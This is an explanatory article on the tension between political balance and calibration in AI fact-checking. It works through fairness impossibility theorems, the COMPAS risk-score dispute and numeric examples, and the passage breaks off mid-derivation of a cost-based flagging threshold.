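# Can politically balanced AI answers stay calibrated when one side makes more false claims?

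## Accuracy and political balance in a chatbot's answers

Political balance in a chatbot means, roughly, that it treats people and positions from opposing political camps alike. Accuracy means that its statements are true and that it sounds no surer than the evidence allows. Governments and developers want both. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order, restricts US agencies to buying language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to write replies) whose developers follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic commits its chatbot, Claude, to accurate and balanced political answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), however, there is no consensus on what counts as political bias in AI, and a model that sticks to the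 facts can look biased when the facts on a contested issue favour one side.

Suppose a model checks 1,000 political claims from each of two invented camps, Side A and Side B, and that 200 of Side A's claims and 400 of Side B's are false. If the model balanced its verdicts by calling 300 claims false on each side, it would have to make mistakes even if it knew every answer. At least 100 of the Side A claims it called false would be true, and it would miss at least 100 of Side B's false claims. Most people who want balance would probably accept a model that is equally prone to error about both camps, but that is also hard to achieve.

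### Verdicts, refusals and arguments

The problem arises most plainly when a chatbot judges whether a claim is true. Users of the social network X tag its chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that this question was the most common message to the bot in its first six months on the platform. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two.

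A chatbot can also refuse, or hedge so heavily that the reader gets no answer. A refusal is neither true nor false, so an evaluator has to compare how often the model refuses matching requests from opposite sides. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists refusal without a valid reason as one of five forms of political bias, separate from one-sided coverage and from presenting political opinions as the model's own.

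Users also ask chatbots for deliberately one-sided arguments, such as a speech for a new tax or a letter against it. OpenAI exempts these requests from its definition of one-sided coverage, but evaluators can still compare the effort a model puts into each side. In Anthropic's tests, a model does poorly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% for engaging evenly with prompts from across the political spectrum. These scores don't measure how well a model checks facts, and a model could do well at either task and badly at the other.

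Error rates apply directly only to verdicts, because only a verdict can be right or wrong about a claim. They apply indirectly to refusals and arguments when a model declines a request or writes a weaker case because it treats the underlying claim as false.

### Scores, flags and errors

A side's *base rate* is the share of its claims that are false, which is 20% for Side A and 40% for Side B. A base rate describes only a stated set of claims, here the 2,000 that somebody collected.

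A model can seldom determine with certainty that a claim is false. Its *score* for a claim is the probability it gives that the claim is false. If the score is above a cut-off, called the *threshold*, the model produces a *flag*, a verdict that the claim is false. Engineers can calculate the score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible next words, or they can have the model write out its judgement, but the two methods do not line up exactly. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports that it could not perfectly match the confidence thresholds of two models that graded political answers, one by each method.

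Statisticians use "positive" for whatever a test looks for, even if it is something bad. In fact-checking, the test looks for false claims, so a "false positive" is a true claim that the model flags as false. A plainer name for this mistake is a *false alarm*. A *miss* is a false claim that the model doesn't flag.

Scores are *calibrated* when they match frequencies, so that about 60% of the claims scored at 60% are false. *Calibration by side* is stricter because the scores must match frequencies within Side A's claims and within Side B's. A model that scored all 2,000 claims at 30% would be calibrated overall, since 600 of them are false, but it would overestimate the chance that a Side A claim is false and underestimate it for Side B. Calibration by side matters in practice because without it, people who use the scores have an incentive to interpret the same score differently for different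 groups, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

A calibrated score is not necessarily useful. A model that gave every claim from Side A 20% and every claim from Side B 40% would be perfectly calibrated by side if those scores matched the actual rates, but it could not distinguish true claims from false ones within either side. Columbia University's *Calibration and bias* (2023), a set of lecture slides, contains the same warning about constant scores.

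A moderately skilled checker might score a claim 60% when something about it looks wrong and 10% otherwise, and flag every claim that scores above 50%. In this example, it gives the higher score to 200 claims and the lower to 800 on Side A, and the higher to 600 and the lower to 400 on Side B. If both scores are calibrated on both sides, these numbers determine the remaining counts.

| | Side A | Side B |
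|---|---|---|
| False claims, flagged | 120 | 360 |
| False claims, missed | 80 | 40 |
| True claims, flagged | 80 | 240 |
| True claims, passed | 720 | 360 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are false. It is 60% on both Side A (120 out of 200) and Side B (360 out of 600). The *false alarm rate* is the share of true claims that the model flags, which is 10% on Side A (80 out of 800) and 40% on Side B (240 out of 600). The *miss rate* is the share of false claims that the model fails to flag, which is 40% on Side A (80 out of 200) and 10% on Side B (40 out of 400).

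A supporter of Side B can therefore complain, correctly, that the checker is four times as likely to flag a true statement from Side B as one from Side A, and four times as likely to miss a false statement from Side A as one from Side B. The checker's maker can reply, also correctly, that a flagged statement is equally likely to be false whichever side made it. These claims are compatible because they use different denominators. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are false, while the false alarm rate is the share of true statements that are flagged and the miss rate is the share of false statements that are not flagged.

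Precision is equal here partly because the simple set-up has only one score above the threshold. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that calibrated scores can still yield unequal precision when groups are distributed differently across the scores above the threshold. If most of Side B's flagged claims scored 90% and most of Side A's scored 60%, flags on Side B's claims would be right more often, even with calibrated scores.

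### The COMPAS dispute

The same dispute became famous in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as a flag. Among defendants with no new arrest, the program had flagged 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white ones low risk. The disparity in false flags remained when ProPublica counted only the highest band of scores, with black defendants three times as likely as white ones to get a false high-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against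 black defendants.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion "unequivocally". The company, which made COMPAS, pointed to precision, and the journalists' own tables supported it, with 63% for black defendants and 59% for white ones. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) also found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of seven reoffended. (COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities, so calibration here meant only that a given score went with the same reoffending rate in each group.) The base rates differed, however. Chouldechova puts them at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones in these data. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported later that year that four research groups, working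 separately, had found that no such score could satisfy both parties when base rates were unequal.

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this kind of conflict between definitions of fairness to arguments over educational and employment tests after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. An early definition, similar to calibration by group, treated a test as unbiased if it did not consistently over- or underpredict any group's results. Critics objected that this ignored the different false positive and false negative rates that appear when groups have different base rates. In 1971, Richard Darlington proved that a test cannot satisfy both this definition and a rival one unless it predicts perfectly or group membership is uncorrelated with the outcome.

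### From defendants to political claims

The same arithmetic applies in full here. It requires two groups with different base rates, a yes-or-no fact about each item, and verdicts that are sometimes wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result holds however the scores are produced, so it would apply to a newsroom's human fact-checkers as well as to a language model.

The moral stakes are different. A defendant with an undeserved high score may wait for trial in jail. An error about a claim doesn't harm the claim itself, but a false alarm damages the speaker's credibility, and false alarms and misses both mislead the reader. The reader mostly benefits from getting the right answer about this claim, and it is not obvious that equal error rates between camps add anything for the reader.

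There is also no standard list of political claims to count. Each defendant in the Broward County data was one person with one county record, but a political claim may appear once in a speech or a million times in reposts, and members of both camps may repeat it. Someone has to decide what counts as one claim and which side it belongs to, and those decisions determine the base rate of false claims. A change in the base rate can affect some accuracy measures more than others, as an error in the COMPAS data illustrates. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that a data-processing error had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changed precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

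Suppose the collector gathers twice as many of Side A's false claims, 400 instead of 200, along with the same 800 true ones. The checker flags 240 of the false claims and 80 of the true ones, so its miss rate is still 40% and its false alarm rate is still 10%. But its precision rises from 60% to 75%, and the claims it scored at 60% are now false 75% of the time. The model is no longer calibrated, even though it hasn't changed. Anyone who describes a political fact-checker as calibrated therefore needs to specify which claims it was calibrated on.

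A fact-checker has an advantage over COMPAS, which had to predict events that had not happened yet. A claim about last year's unemployment figure is already true or false when the model receives it, and a model with web search can look the figure up. Kleinberg and colleagues allow two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction, and a checker may come fairly close to perfect prediction for simple claims with good records.

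People disagree about whether many political claims are true, so the *label*, meaning the judgement of true or false against which developers train or test a model, is itself open to challenge. Corbett-Davies and colleagues raised this problem about COMPAS, noting that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods could produce more arrests for the same conduct, so rearrest might be a biased measure of reoffending. In fact-checking, the label is usually a professional's opinion. For example, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how well models reproduced the verdicts of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. Professionals also disagree with one another; Renault and colleagues found that human fact-checkers agreed 64.0% of the time on a sample of 100 posts. A false alarm rate measured against such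 labels mixes the model's mistakes with the labellers', and if the labellers favour one side, their bias will account for some of the measured gap between the sides. Whether real parties differ in how often they make false claims depends heavily on who does the labelling.

Some political statements are value judgements, such as "The city ought to make its buses free," rather than factual claims, such as "The city raised bus fares last year." Some philosophers hold that value judgements are also true or false, but fare records can't settle whether buses ought to be free. A fact-checker cannot count the share of a camp's values that are false, so base rates, calibration and error rates don't apply, and a model can treat two such positions equally without misreporting anything. The White House order relies on a similar distinction. It requires truthful answers to prompts for factual information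 or analysis, and it tells developers not to intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

Ordinary political sentences often mix factual claims with value judgments. "Free buses were a failure in the next town" rests on passenger numbers and costs, which a model can check, but also on a standard of success, which is a matter of judgment. A model that flags the whole sentence is judging the standard as well as the numbers, while one that treats it all as opinion may leave wrong numbers uncorrected. It would do better to check the figures and leave the standard to the reader, although the two political sides may well disagree about which figures "failure" refers to.

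## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The moderately skilled checker described above was calibrated on both sides, yet it was four times as likely to flag a true claim from Side B as one from Side A. The size of that gap depends on the numbers chosen, but an imperfect checker can seldom avoid some kind of gap in error rates when base rates differ. Two theorems, one about flags and one about scores, explain why using only school algebra. They prove less than is often assumed, because calibrated scores can sometimes produce flags with equal error rates.

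### Equal precision and unequal false alarms

Chouldechova works from the four counts in a table like the one above. If one side makes N claims and its base rate is p, then pN of those claims are false. The checker correctly flags pN × (1 − miss rate) of them.

Precision determines how many wrong flags come with the correct ones. At 80% precision, one flag in five is wrong, which makes one wrong flag for every four correct ones. In general there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong flags for each correct flag. Multiplying the two quantities gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the side's (1 − p)N true claims gives the false alarm rate:

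false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The number of claims, N, cancels out. The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for every checker that catches at least one false claim. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the number of false claims per true claim. It is 0.25 for Side A, where 20% of claims are false, and 0.67 for Side B, where 40% are.

Suppose a checker has 80% precision and a 20% miss rate on both sides.

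| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, flagged | 160 | 320 |
| False claims, missed | 40 | 80 |
| True claims, flagged | 40 | 80 |
| True claims, passed | 760 | 520 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 13.3% |

Side B has twice as many false claims, so the checker correctly flags twice as many claims there. At the same precision, it also wrongly flags twice as many, 80 instead of 40. Those 80 come from a smaller pool of true claims, 600 instead of 800.

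A designer could instead require equal error rates, with the checker missing 20% of false claims and wrongly flagging 10% of true ones on both sides. It would make 160 correct and 80 wrong flags on Side A, and 320 correct and 60 wrong flags on Side B. Flags would be right 67% of the time for Side A and 84% of the time for Side B. Now Side A's supporters would have the grievance, because a third of the flags on their claims would be wrong.

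*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) states that when base rates differ, a checker can have equal precision and equal error rates only if it makes no false alarms or catches no false claims. For example, a checker that flags a claim only when it has conclusive evidence might never flag a true claim but catch only half of the false ones on each side. Its precision would be 100% on both sides, and its error rates would match. But among the claims it passed, 100 of the 900 from Side A would be false (11%), compared with 200 of the 800 from Side B (25%). A reader who assumed that unflagged claims were true would therefore be wrong more often about Side B.

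The false alarm rate also depends on how many easy true claims the collection contains. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate can fall while the number of people wrongly flagged stays the same, because the number of true negatives grows. If someone added 800 obviously true statements from Side B to the table above and the checker passed them all, its 80 false alarms would be spread over 1,400 true claims. The false alarm rate would drop from 13.3% to 5.7%, close to Side A's 5%, though no existing verdict had changed. A gap in false alarm rates, or the lack of one, therefore partly reflects which claims were collected.

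### The theorem about scores

A model that reports probabilities need not flag anything, so a theorem about flags doesn't cover it. Kleinberg and colleagues consider the scores themselves and ask for three things:

- The scores are calibrated by side.
- True claims have the same average score on both sides.
- False claims have the same average score on both sides.

The conditions on averages extend equal error rates to probabilities. A true claim with a score of 30% counts as three-tenths of a false alarm, and a false claim with a score of 70% counts as three-tenths of a miss. By the theorem, a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the two base rates are equal or perfect prediction is possible.

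The proof starts from calibration, which means that if 50 of one side's claims are scored at 60%, 30 of them are false. The 50 scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so the side's scores add up to its number of false claims, and its average score equals its base rate, p.

Now let x be the average score of the side's true claims and y the average score of its false claims. True claims make up a share 1 − p of the total and false claims a share p, so the overall average is

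(1 − p)x + py = p

For Side A this is 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, or y = 1 − 4x. For Side B it is 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4, or y = 1 − 1.5x. Equal treatment requires the same x and y to satisfy both equations, which happens only when x is 0 and y is 1. Scores range from 0 to 1, so these averages are possible only if every true claim scores 0 and every false claim scores 1, meaning the model classifies every claim correctly and with complete certainty.

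Suppose instead that a calibrated model gives false claims an average score of 70% on both sides. Calibration requires all scores to average 20% on Side A and 40% on Side B, so true claims must average 7.5% on Side A and 20% on Side B. A perfect model would put all of Side B's extra score on its additional false claims, but an imperfect one can't tell exactly which claims those are, so some of it goes to true claims.

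If the base rates are equal, the two equations become the same, so equal treatment is possible but not guaranteed. Suppose 20% of the claims are false on both sides, but the model has better evidence about Side A's favourite subjects. It might give false claims an average 90% probability of being false on Side A and 70% on Side B. True claims would then average 2.5% on Side A and 7.5% on Side B. The model could remove the difference by giving every claim 20%, which would satisfy all three conditions, but readers couldn't use the scores to distinguish true claims from false ones. The other exception, perfect prediction, requires the available evidence to settle every claim in the collection.

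Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) analyses people who change their behaviour in response to a classifier, so different rewards or penalties could bring two groups' base rates together. The paper proves that if compliance is systematically harder for one group, achieving both equal precision and equal error rates requires different rewards or penalties for the two groups. Otherwise, the same ones can suffice. For political speech, different penalties might mean that a flag reduces a Side B speaker's reach more than a Side A speaker's, which few people would call balanced.

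### Why calibration does not ensure equal precision

When scores are calibrated, precision equals the average score of the flagged claims. That average can differ between sides, so calibrated scores can still have unequal precision. People easily confuse the two theorems because calibration and equal precision sound alike.

In the October 2016 version of the paper, Chouldechova wrote that one could easily verify that calibrated scores have equal precision after a cut-off. Chouldechova corrected this claim in the 2017 version.

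A calibrated score can have similar precision in two groups but very different error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates such a score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common threshold of 50%, precision is 73.1% in the first group and 68.5% in the second. The false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%.

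The gap in precision is wider in other data. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) studied US credit scores used to predict who will repay. Among the people whom the most accurate rule classified as likely to repay, 91% of white borrowers and 79% of black borrowers did so. Benger and Ligett's method brought precision to 91% for both groups and also equalised the share of repayers among the people it classified as likely to default. Overall accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. A simple threshold could not produce this result for the white group, so the rule had to decide some cases partly at random. On census data used to predict income for men and women, a similar correction reduced accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

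A developer who has calibrated a fact-checker separately for each side therefore can't assume that its flags are equally reliable on both. Neither theorem alone rules out calibrated scores whose flags have equal error rates, because Chouldechova's result concerns equal precision and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns average scores.

### Calibration with one equal error rate

One way to relax the conditions is to keep calibration and equalise only one kind of error. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) worked out when this is possible and what drawbacks it has. They measure errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues do. The false alarm measure is x, the average score of true claims. The miss measure is 1 − y, the average amount by which the scores of false claims fall short of 100%.

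For a calibrated model, the equation above fixes the miss measure at four times the false alarm measure on Side A and one and a half times on Side B. Within each side, the model therefore can't reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, as it could by moving a threshold. Both measures rise or fall together, depending on how good the model's information is.

To equalise one error, the developer has to improve the model on the side where that error is larger or make it worse on the other side. If the model is already as good as the evidence permits, only the second option is left. Pleiss and colleagues' method withholds information by replacing the model's score with the group's base rate for a randomly chosen share of the better-served group. About 20% of the claims in a random sample from Side A are false, so a score of 20% for each of them is calibrated.

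Suppose the model's scores average 5% for Side A's true claims and 10% for Side B's, and 80% and 85% for their false claims. To raise the average for Side A's true claims to 10%, the developer must discard the model's scores for one-third of Side A's claims and give each of them 20% instead. True claims now average 10% on both sides. But the average for Side A's false claims falls from 80% to 60%, which widens the gap with Side B from 5 percentage points to 25. Side B's readers gain nothing, since the scores for Side B's claims haven't changed.

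Sometimes even this is impossible. In the earlier example, true claims averaged 7.5% on Side A and 20% on Side B. To raise Side A's average to match, the developer would have to replace every Side A score with that side's base rate, which is 20%. If Side B's average were any higher, no calibrated scores for Side A could match it.

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. When they equalised false negatives between women and men in income predictions, the gap in false positives grew. For heart disease, they equalised a weighted cost that counted a false negative three times as much as a false positive. Middle-aged and older patients already had similar costs, so the method changed little. With COMPAS, the method could not equalise false positives, because the white defendants' scores would have had to be less informative than giving everyone the same score.

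They also proved that no calibrated method can meet the same goal with fewer errors if the original models can't be improved, though another method might distribute the errors less arbitrarily. The randomness is still hard to defend. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* raises the related objection that a court setting bail would detain unlucky defendants instead of the riskiest ones if it degraded its risk estimates until false positive rates matched. A fact-checker that ignored good evidence on a randomly chosen third of one camp's claims would have trouble explaining those verdicts to readers.

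### When calibrated scores do give equal error rates

A developer has more options if the model's output is a flag. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration of the scores but equal error rates only of the flags produced by applying a common threshold to those scores. These requirements can both be met even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

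A set of flags can come from calibrated scores with a threshold t if and only if, on each side, at least a share t of the flagged claims and less than a share t of the passed claims are false. The condition is necessary because calibration makes the share of false claims in each group equal the group's average score, which is at least t for flagged claims and below t for passed ones. It is sufficient because a developer can give every flagged claim its side's precision as its score, and every passed claim the share of false claims among those the checker passed on that side.

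The checker with 20% misses and 10% false alarms on both sides meets this condition at a threshold of 50%.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged claims | 66.7% (160 of 240 false) | 84.2% (320 of 380 false) |
| Score of passed claims | 5.3% (40 of 760 false) | 12.9% (80 of 620 false) |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% |

These scores are perfectly calibrated by side, and the error rates are equal. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds because the average scores differ. True claims average about 11% on Side A and 20% on Side B, and false claims average 54% and 70%. Chouldechova's identity also holds because precision differs. A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives a more lopsided example in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other are positive cases. In both groups, a classifier flags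 every positive case and 20% of the negative cases. The calibrated score for a flagged case is 95% in the first group and 56% in the second.

Whether such scores exist for a real model depends on its accuracy, the base rates and the threshold. With a 50% threshold, at least half of the claims flagged on Side A must be false. Side A has four true claims for every false one, so the share of false claims the checker catches must be at least four times the share of true claims it wrongly flags. The checker in the table catches 80% and wrongly flags 10%, a ratio of eight, so it meets this condition. If the threshold is above both base rates or below both, such scores always exist, but the checker may be useless because it flags nothing or everything.

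A threshold between the base rates is more demanding. At 30%, a model whose only information was which side a claim came from would flag all of Side B's claims and none of Side A's. By Reich and Vijaykumar's formula, a model can have calibrated scores and equal error rates at this threshold only if it can catch more than about 57% of each side's false claims while flagging a third of that side's true ones. That isn't a high standard, and better evidence makes it easier to meet.

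The two sides' best possible trade-offs between misses and false alarms will seldom match, so, according to the blog post, exact equality is unlikely in practice. Reich and Vijaykumar get around this by changing some scores at random, which makes the model less informative on the side where it performs better. They choose the changes so that the scores stay calibrated and lose as little accuracy as possible. Applied to COMPAS with a cut-off of 54%, the method removed the gap in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated.

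Pleiss and colleagues had found that calibrated scores on COMPAS data could not equalize even one error rate, but they measured errors by average scores. Errors measured this way can only rise when a model loses information. Errors in flags can rise or fall, because a less informative score may fall below the threshold, which removes a false alarm or adds a miss. This gives the developer a second way to equalize error rates between two groups.

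Reich and Vijaykumar also designed scores for a hypothetical lender to use on applicants with more and less education. With the most accurate scores, the lender approved 79.5% of the more educated applicants who could repay and 66.1% of the less educated ones. Calibrated scores that equalised these rates gave 72.7% for both groups and increased the lender's loss by only about 3%. Removing sensitive information from the data did worse, with approval rates of 60.3% and 51.8% and a larger loss.

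Error rates that are equal at one threshold may differ at others. At a threshold of 75%, the scores in the table would flag none of Side A's claims and 380 of Side B's. Reich and Vijaykumar's method can keep error rates equal across a range of thresholds by assigning no scores within that range, but this makes the scores less accurate. Error rates can't be equal at every threshold, because true claims would then have the same distribution of scores on both sides, and so would false claims. The average scores would therefore match, and the original theorem would apply. A chatbot that gives only verdicts could use this method, but one that reports probabilities lets readers choose their own thresholds, where error rates may differ.

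A developer could instead leave the calibrated scores alone and use a different threshold for each side. In the simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% for the group with the lower base rate brought its false positive rate to 26.9% and its false negative rate to 26.6%, close to the other group's 26.7% and 28.2%. Those rates imply that precision in the group fell from 68.5% to about 54%. A fact-checker using these thresholds would flag a claim with a 40% chance of being false only if it came from the side that makes fewer false claims.

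### How large the conflict is

The exact theorems don't show how much a realistic model has to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version: a method that nearly satisfies their three conditions must have nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Smola and Smola give an equation for the size of the conflict. For calibrated scores and these two sides, it is

(base-rate gap) × (Side B's two average-score errors added together) = 0.2 × (gap for false claims) + 0.8 × (gap for true claims)

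Each gap on the right is Side B's average score minus Side A's, weighted by Side A's share of false or true claims. In the example where false claims had an average score of 70% on both sides, Side B's errors were 20% for true claims and 30% for false ones. The left side is the difference in base rates, 0.2, times the sum of those errors, 0.5, which gives 0.1. The right side is also 0.1, because false claims have no gap and true claims have a gap of 12.5 points (20% minus 7.5%) with a weight of 0.8. The weighted total of the gaps shrinks towards zero if either the difference in base rates or the model's error does.

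The next table shows both effects. Each entry is the average score a calibrated model must give to true claims if false claims have the same average score on both sides.

| Average score of false claims | Side A, base rate 20% | Side B, base rate 25% | Side B, base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.67% |

Suppose 20% of one side's claims and 40% of the other's are false. If a calibrated model gives false claims from both sides an average 70% probability of being false, the average probability it gives true claims differs by 12.5 percentage points between the sides. Raising the average for false claims to 99% reduces that gap to less than half a point. The gap is also smaller when the base rates are closer. With rates of 20% and 25%, it is only 2.5 points even for the model that averages 70%.

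The ratio, however, is the same in every row. The average for Side B at a 40% base rate is 2.67 times the average for Side A, and the false alarm rates of 13.3% and 5% in the first table of this section have the same ratio. It depends only on the base rates, as long as precision and miss rates are equal (or, for scores, the averages for false claims). A very accurate checker might wrongly flag 3 in 1,000 true claims from Side A and 8 in 1,000 from Side B. A critic could report that the checker was nearly three times as likely to flag Side B's true claims, while the developer could report a difference of half a percentage point. The ratio makes a better headline, but readers who encounter only a few such mistakes would probably care more about the difference.

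*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) extends the analysis to scores that are calibrated overall but not necessarily by side. It adds the differences in average score between the sides to the miscalibration between the sides at each score, giving each difference more weight where there are many claims and both sides are well represented. The total equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the sides are spread across false and true claims. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the model's scores and the truth, with false claims counted as 1 and true ones as 0.

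In the running example, side B supplies 67% of the false claims and 43% of the true ones, a difference of 0.238. A model that gives each of the 2,000 claims a 30% chance of being false has a mean squared error of 0.21, so the total is 0.238 × 0.21, or 0.05. All of that is miscalibration, because both sides get the same scores. The calibrated model that gives false claims an average score of 70% has a mean squared error of 0.09, so its total is 0.021. All of that is the difference between the two sides' scores for true claims.

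Elzayn and Goldin call this total the "total unfairness budget". An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift the total from one kind of disparity to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. In their experiments with COMPAS data, methods designed to reduce one disparity tended to increase another and raise the total. Adding more informative features reduced the total, which is a good reason to improve the evidence before adjusting scores for balance. But disparities against opposite sides can cancel out in the total, so a small total doesn't prove that every gap is small. Elzayn and Goldin also cite a 2023 empirical study by Bell and colleagues, which found that models could often satisfy several fairness criteria if small violations were acceptable.

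These results all assume that each claim is either true or false. Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can disappear when outcomes come in degrees. In a fact-checking version of their example, the falsity of claims is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model detects only whether a claim is in the upper or lower half. It scores every claim in the upper half 0.75 and every claim in the lower half 0.25. Side B makes 90% of the claims in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, but within each half the two sides' claims are equally false on average. The scores are then calibrated for both sides, and equally false claims get equal scores whichever side made them, although the model is imprecise and Side B's claims are more false on average.

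The example works only because the model can perfectly detect the one respect in which the sides differ. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if one side's share of claims rises or falls steadily with the degree of falsity and the model's average scores never exaggerate differences between claims. A rating scale with several grades of truth might therefore ease the conflict for some sets of claims, but adding a "half true" category would not remove it in general.

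## Five meanings of viewpoint balance

The theorems concern equal error rates, which may not be what people have in mind when they ask a chatbot for balance. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that complete neutrality is out of reach, partly because a position midway between left and right is itself political, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Five meanings of balance cover most of what matters for calibration:

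- *Equal outcomes*: the model gives both sides the same results, for example by flagging the same share of each side's claims.
- *Equal error rates*: the model has the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate on both sides.
- *One standard of evidence*: the model looks equally hard for evidence about both sides' claims and flags them at the same threshold.
- *Speaker-blindness*: the model gives the same claim the same verdict whoever makes it.
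- *Equal help*: the model responds equally well to requests from either side.

The examples below again use 1,000 claims from each side, with 20% of Side A's and 40% of Side B's false.

### Equal outcomes

Suppose a model must flag the same share, f, of each side's claims. If a side makes N claims and a share p of them is false, the model makes fN flags. When f is larger than p, there are more flags than false claims, so at least (f − p)N true claims get a flag. When f is smaller than p, there are too few flags, so at least (p − f)N false claims pass. Over both sides, the number of wrong verdicts is at least

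1,000 × (|f − 0.2| + |f − 0.4|)

The 30% flag rate in the opening example produces 200 wrong verdicts out of 2,000, and no other flag rate does better. At 20%, the model could judge all of Side A's claims correctly but would pass 200 of Side B's false claims. At 40%, it could judge all of Side B's claims correctly but would flag 200 of Side A's true claims.

More accuracy can't bring the total below 200. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make the same objection to requiring equal approval rates for loans. If one group defaults more often, a lender who predicts every default correctly and approves everyone else would break the rule. They also point out that the rates can be equal even when one group is judged less carefully. For example, a fact-checker could find all 200 of Side A's false claims and then flag 200 of Side B's claims at random.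 The flag rates would match, but about 120 of the flags on Side B would be wrong.

Hardt and colleagues also mention a looser version, which resembles an "80% rule" in the legal literature. Here, the lower flag rate would have to be at least 80% of the higher one. An all-knowing fact-checker would still have to make 120 errors, for instance by flagging 40% of Side B's claims and 32% of Side A's.

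Equal outcomes can also mean equal average scores. A calibrated model can't produce these when base rates differ, because its average score on each side equals that side's base rate. It can produce equal flag rates if it is imprecise. For example, it might score 300 of Side A's claims at 60%, 300 of Side B's at 90%, and all the others far below 50%. At a threshold of 50%, it would flag 30% of each side's claims. But as its evidence improved, its scores would move towards 0% and 100% and its flag rates towards the base rates of 20% and 40%, so the flag rates would stay equal only while the model remained fairly inaccurate.

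### Equal error rates

A perfect model makes no errors on either side, so its error rates are equal. Hardt and colleagues consider this a major advantage of equal error rates over equal outcomes, and they note that error rates become easier to equalize as a predictor gets more accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that calibrated average scores conflict with this kind of balance unless the model is perfect.

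Unequal error rates need not come from prejudice. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a forecaster who predicts the weather in two cities for the same ten days, a year ahead. The forecaster gives a daily chance of rain of 80% in City A and 20% in City B, and it rains on eight days in City A and two in City B. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the mayor of City A could complain that the city's two sunny days were as sunny as City B's, yet had a far gloomier forecast. The forecaster can reply that nothing known in advance distinguished those two days from the other eight. A true claim from Side B is in the same position if the available evidence doesn't distinguish it from the false claims around it.

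Relaxing calibration slightly doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose a developer lets average scores miss the base rates, as long as they miss by the same amount on both sides, such as with average scores of 30% for Side A and 50% for Side B. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that even under this weaker condition, the two sides can't have the same average score for true claims and also the same average score for false ones, again unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The result is the same if the average scores must be in the same ratio as the base rates.

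### One standard of evidence

A model with one standard flags every claim whose score is above a common threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* derives such a threshold for bail decisions from the costs of the two possible mistakes, and the reasoning carries over to fact-checking. If a claim has a probability s of being false, passing it does expected harm of s × (harm of a miss), and flagging it does expected harm of (1 − s) × (harm of a false alarm). Flagging is the better choice when

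s > harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

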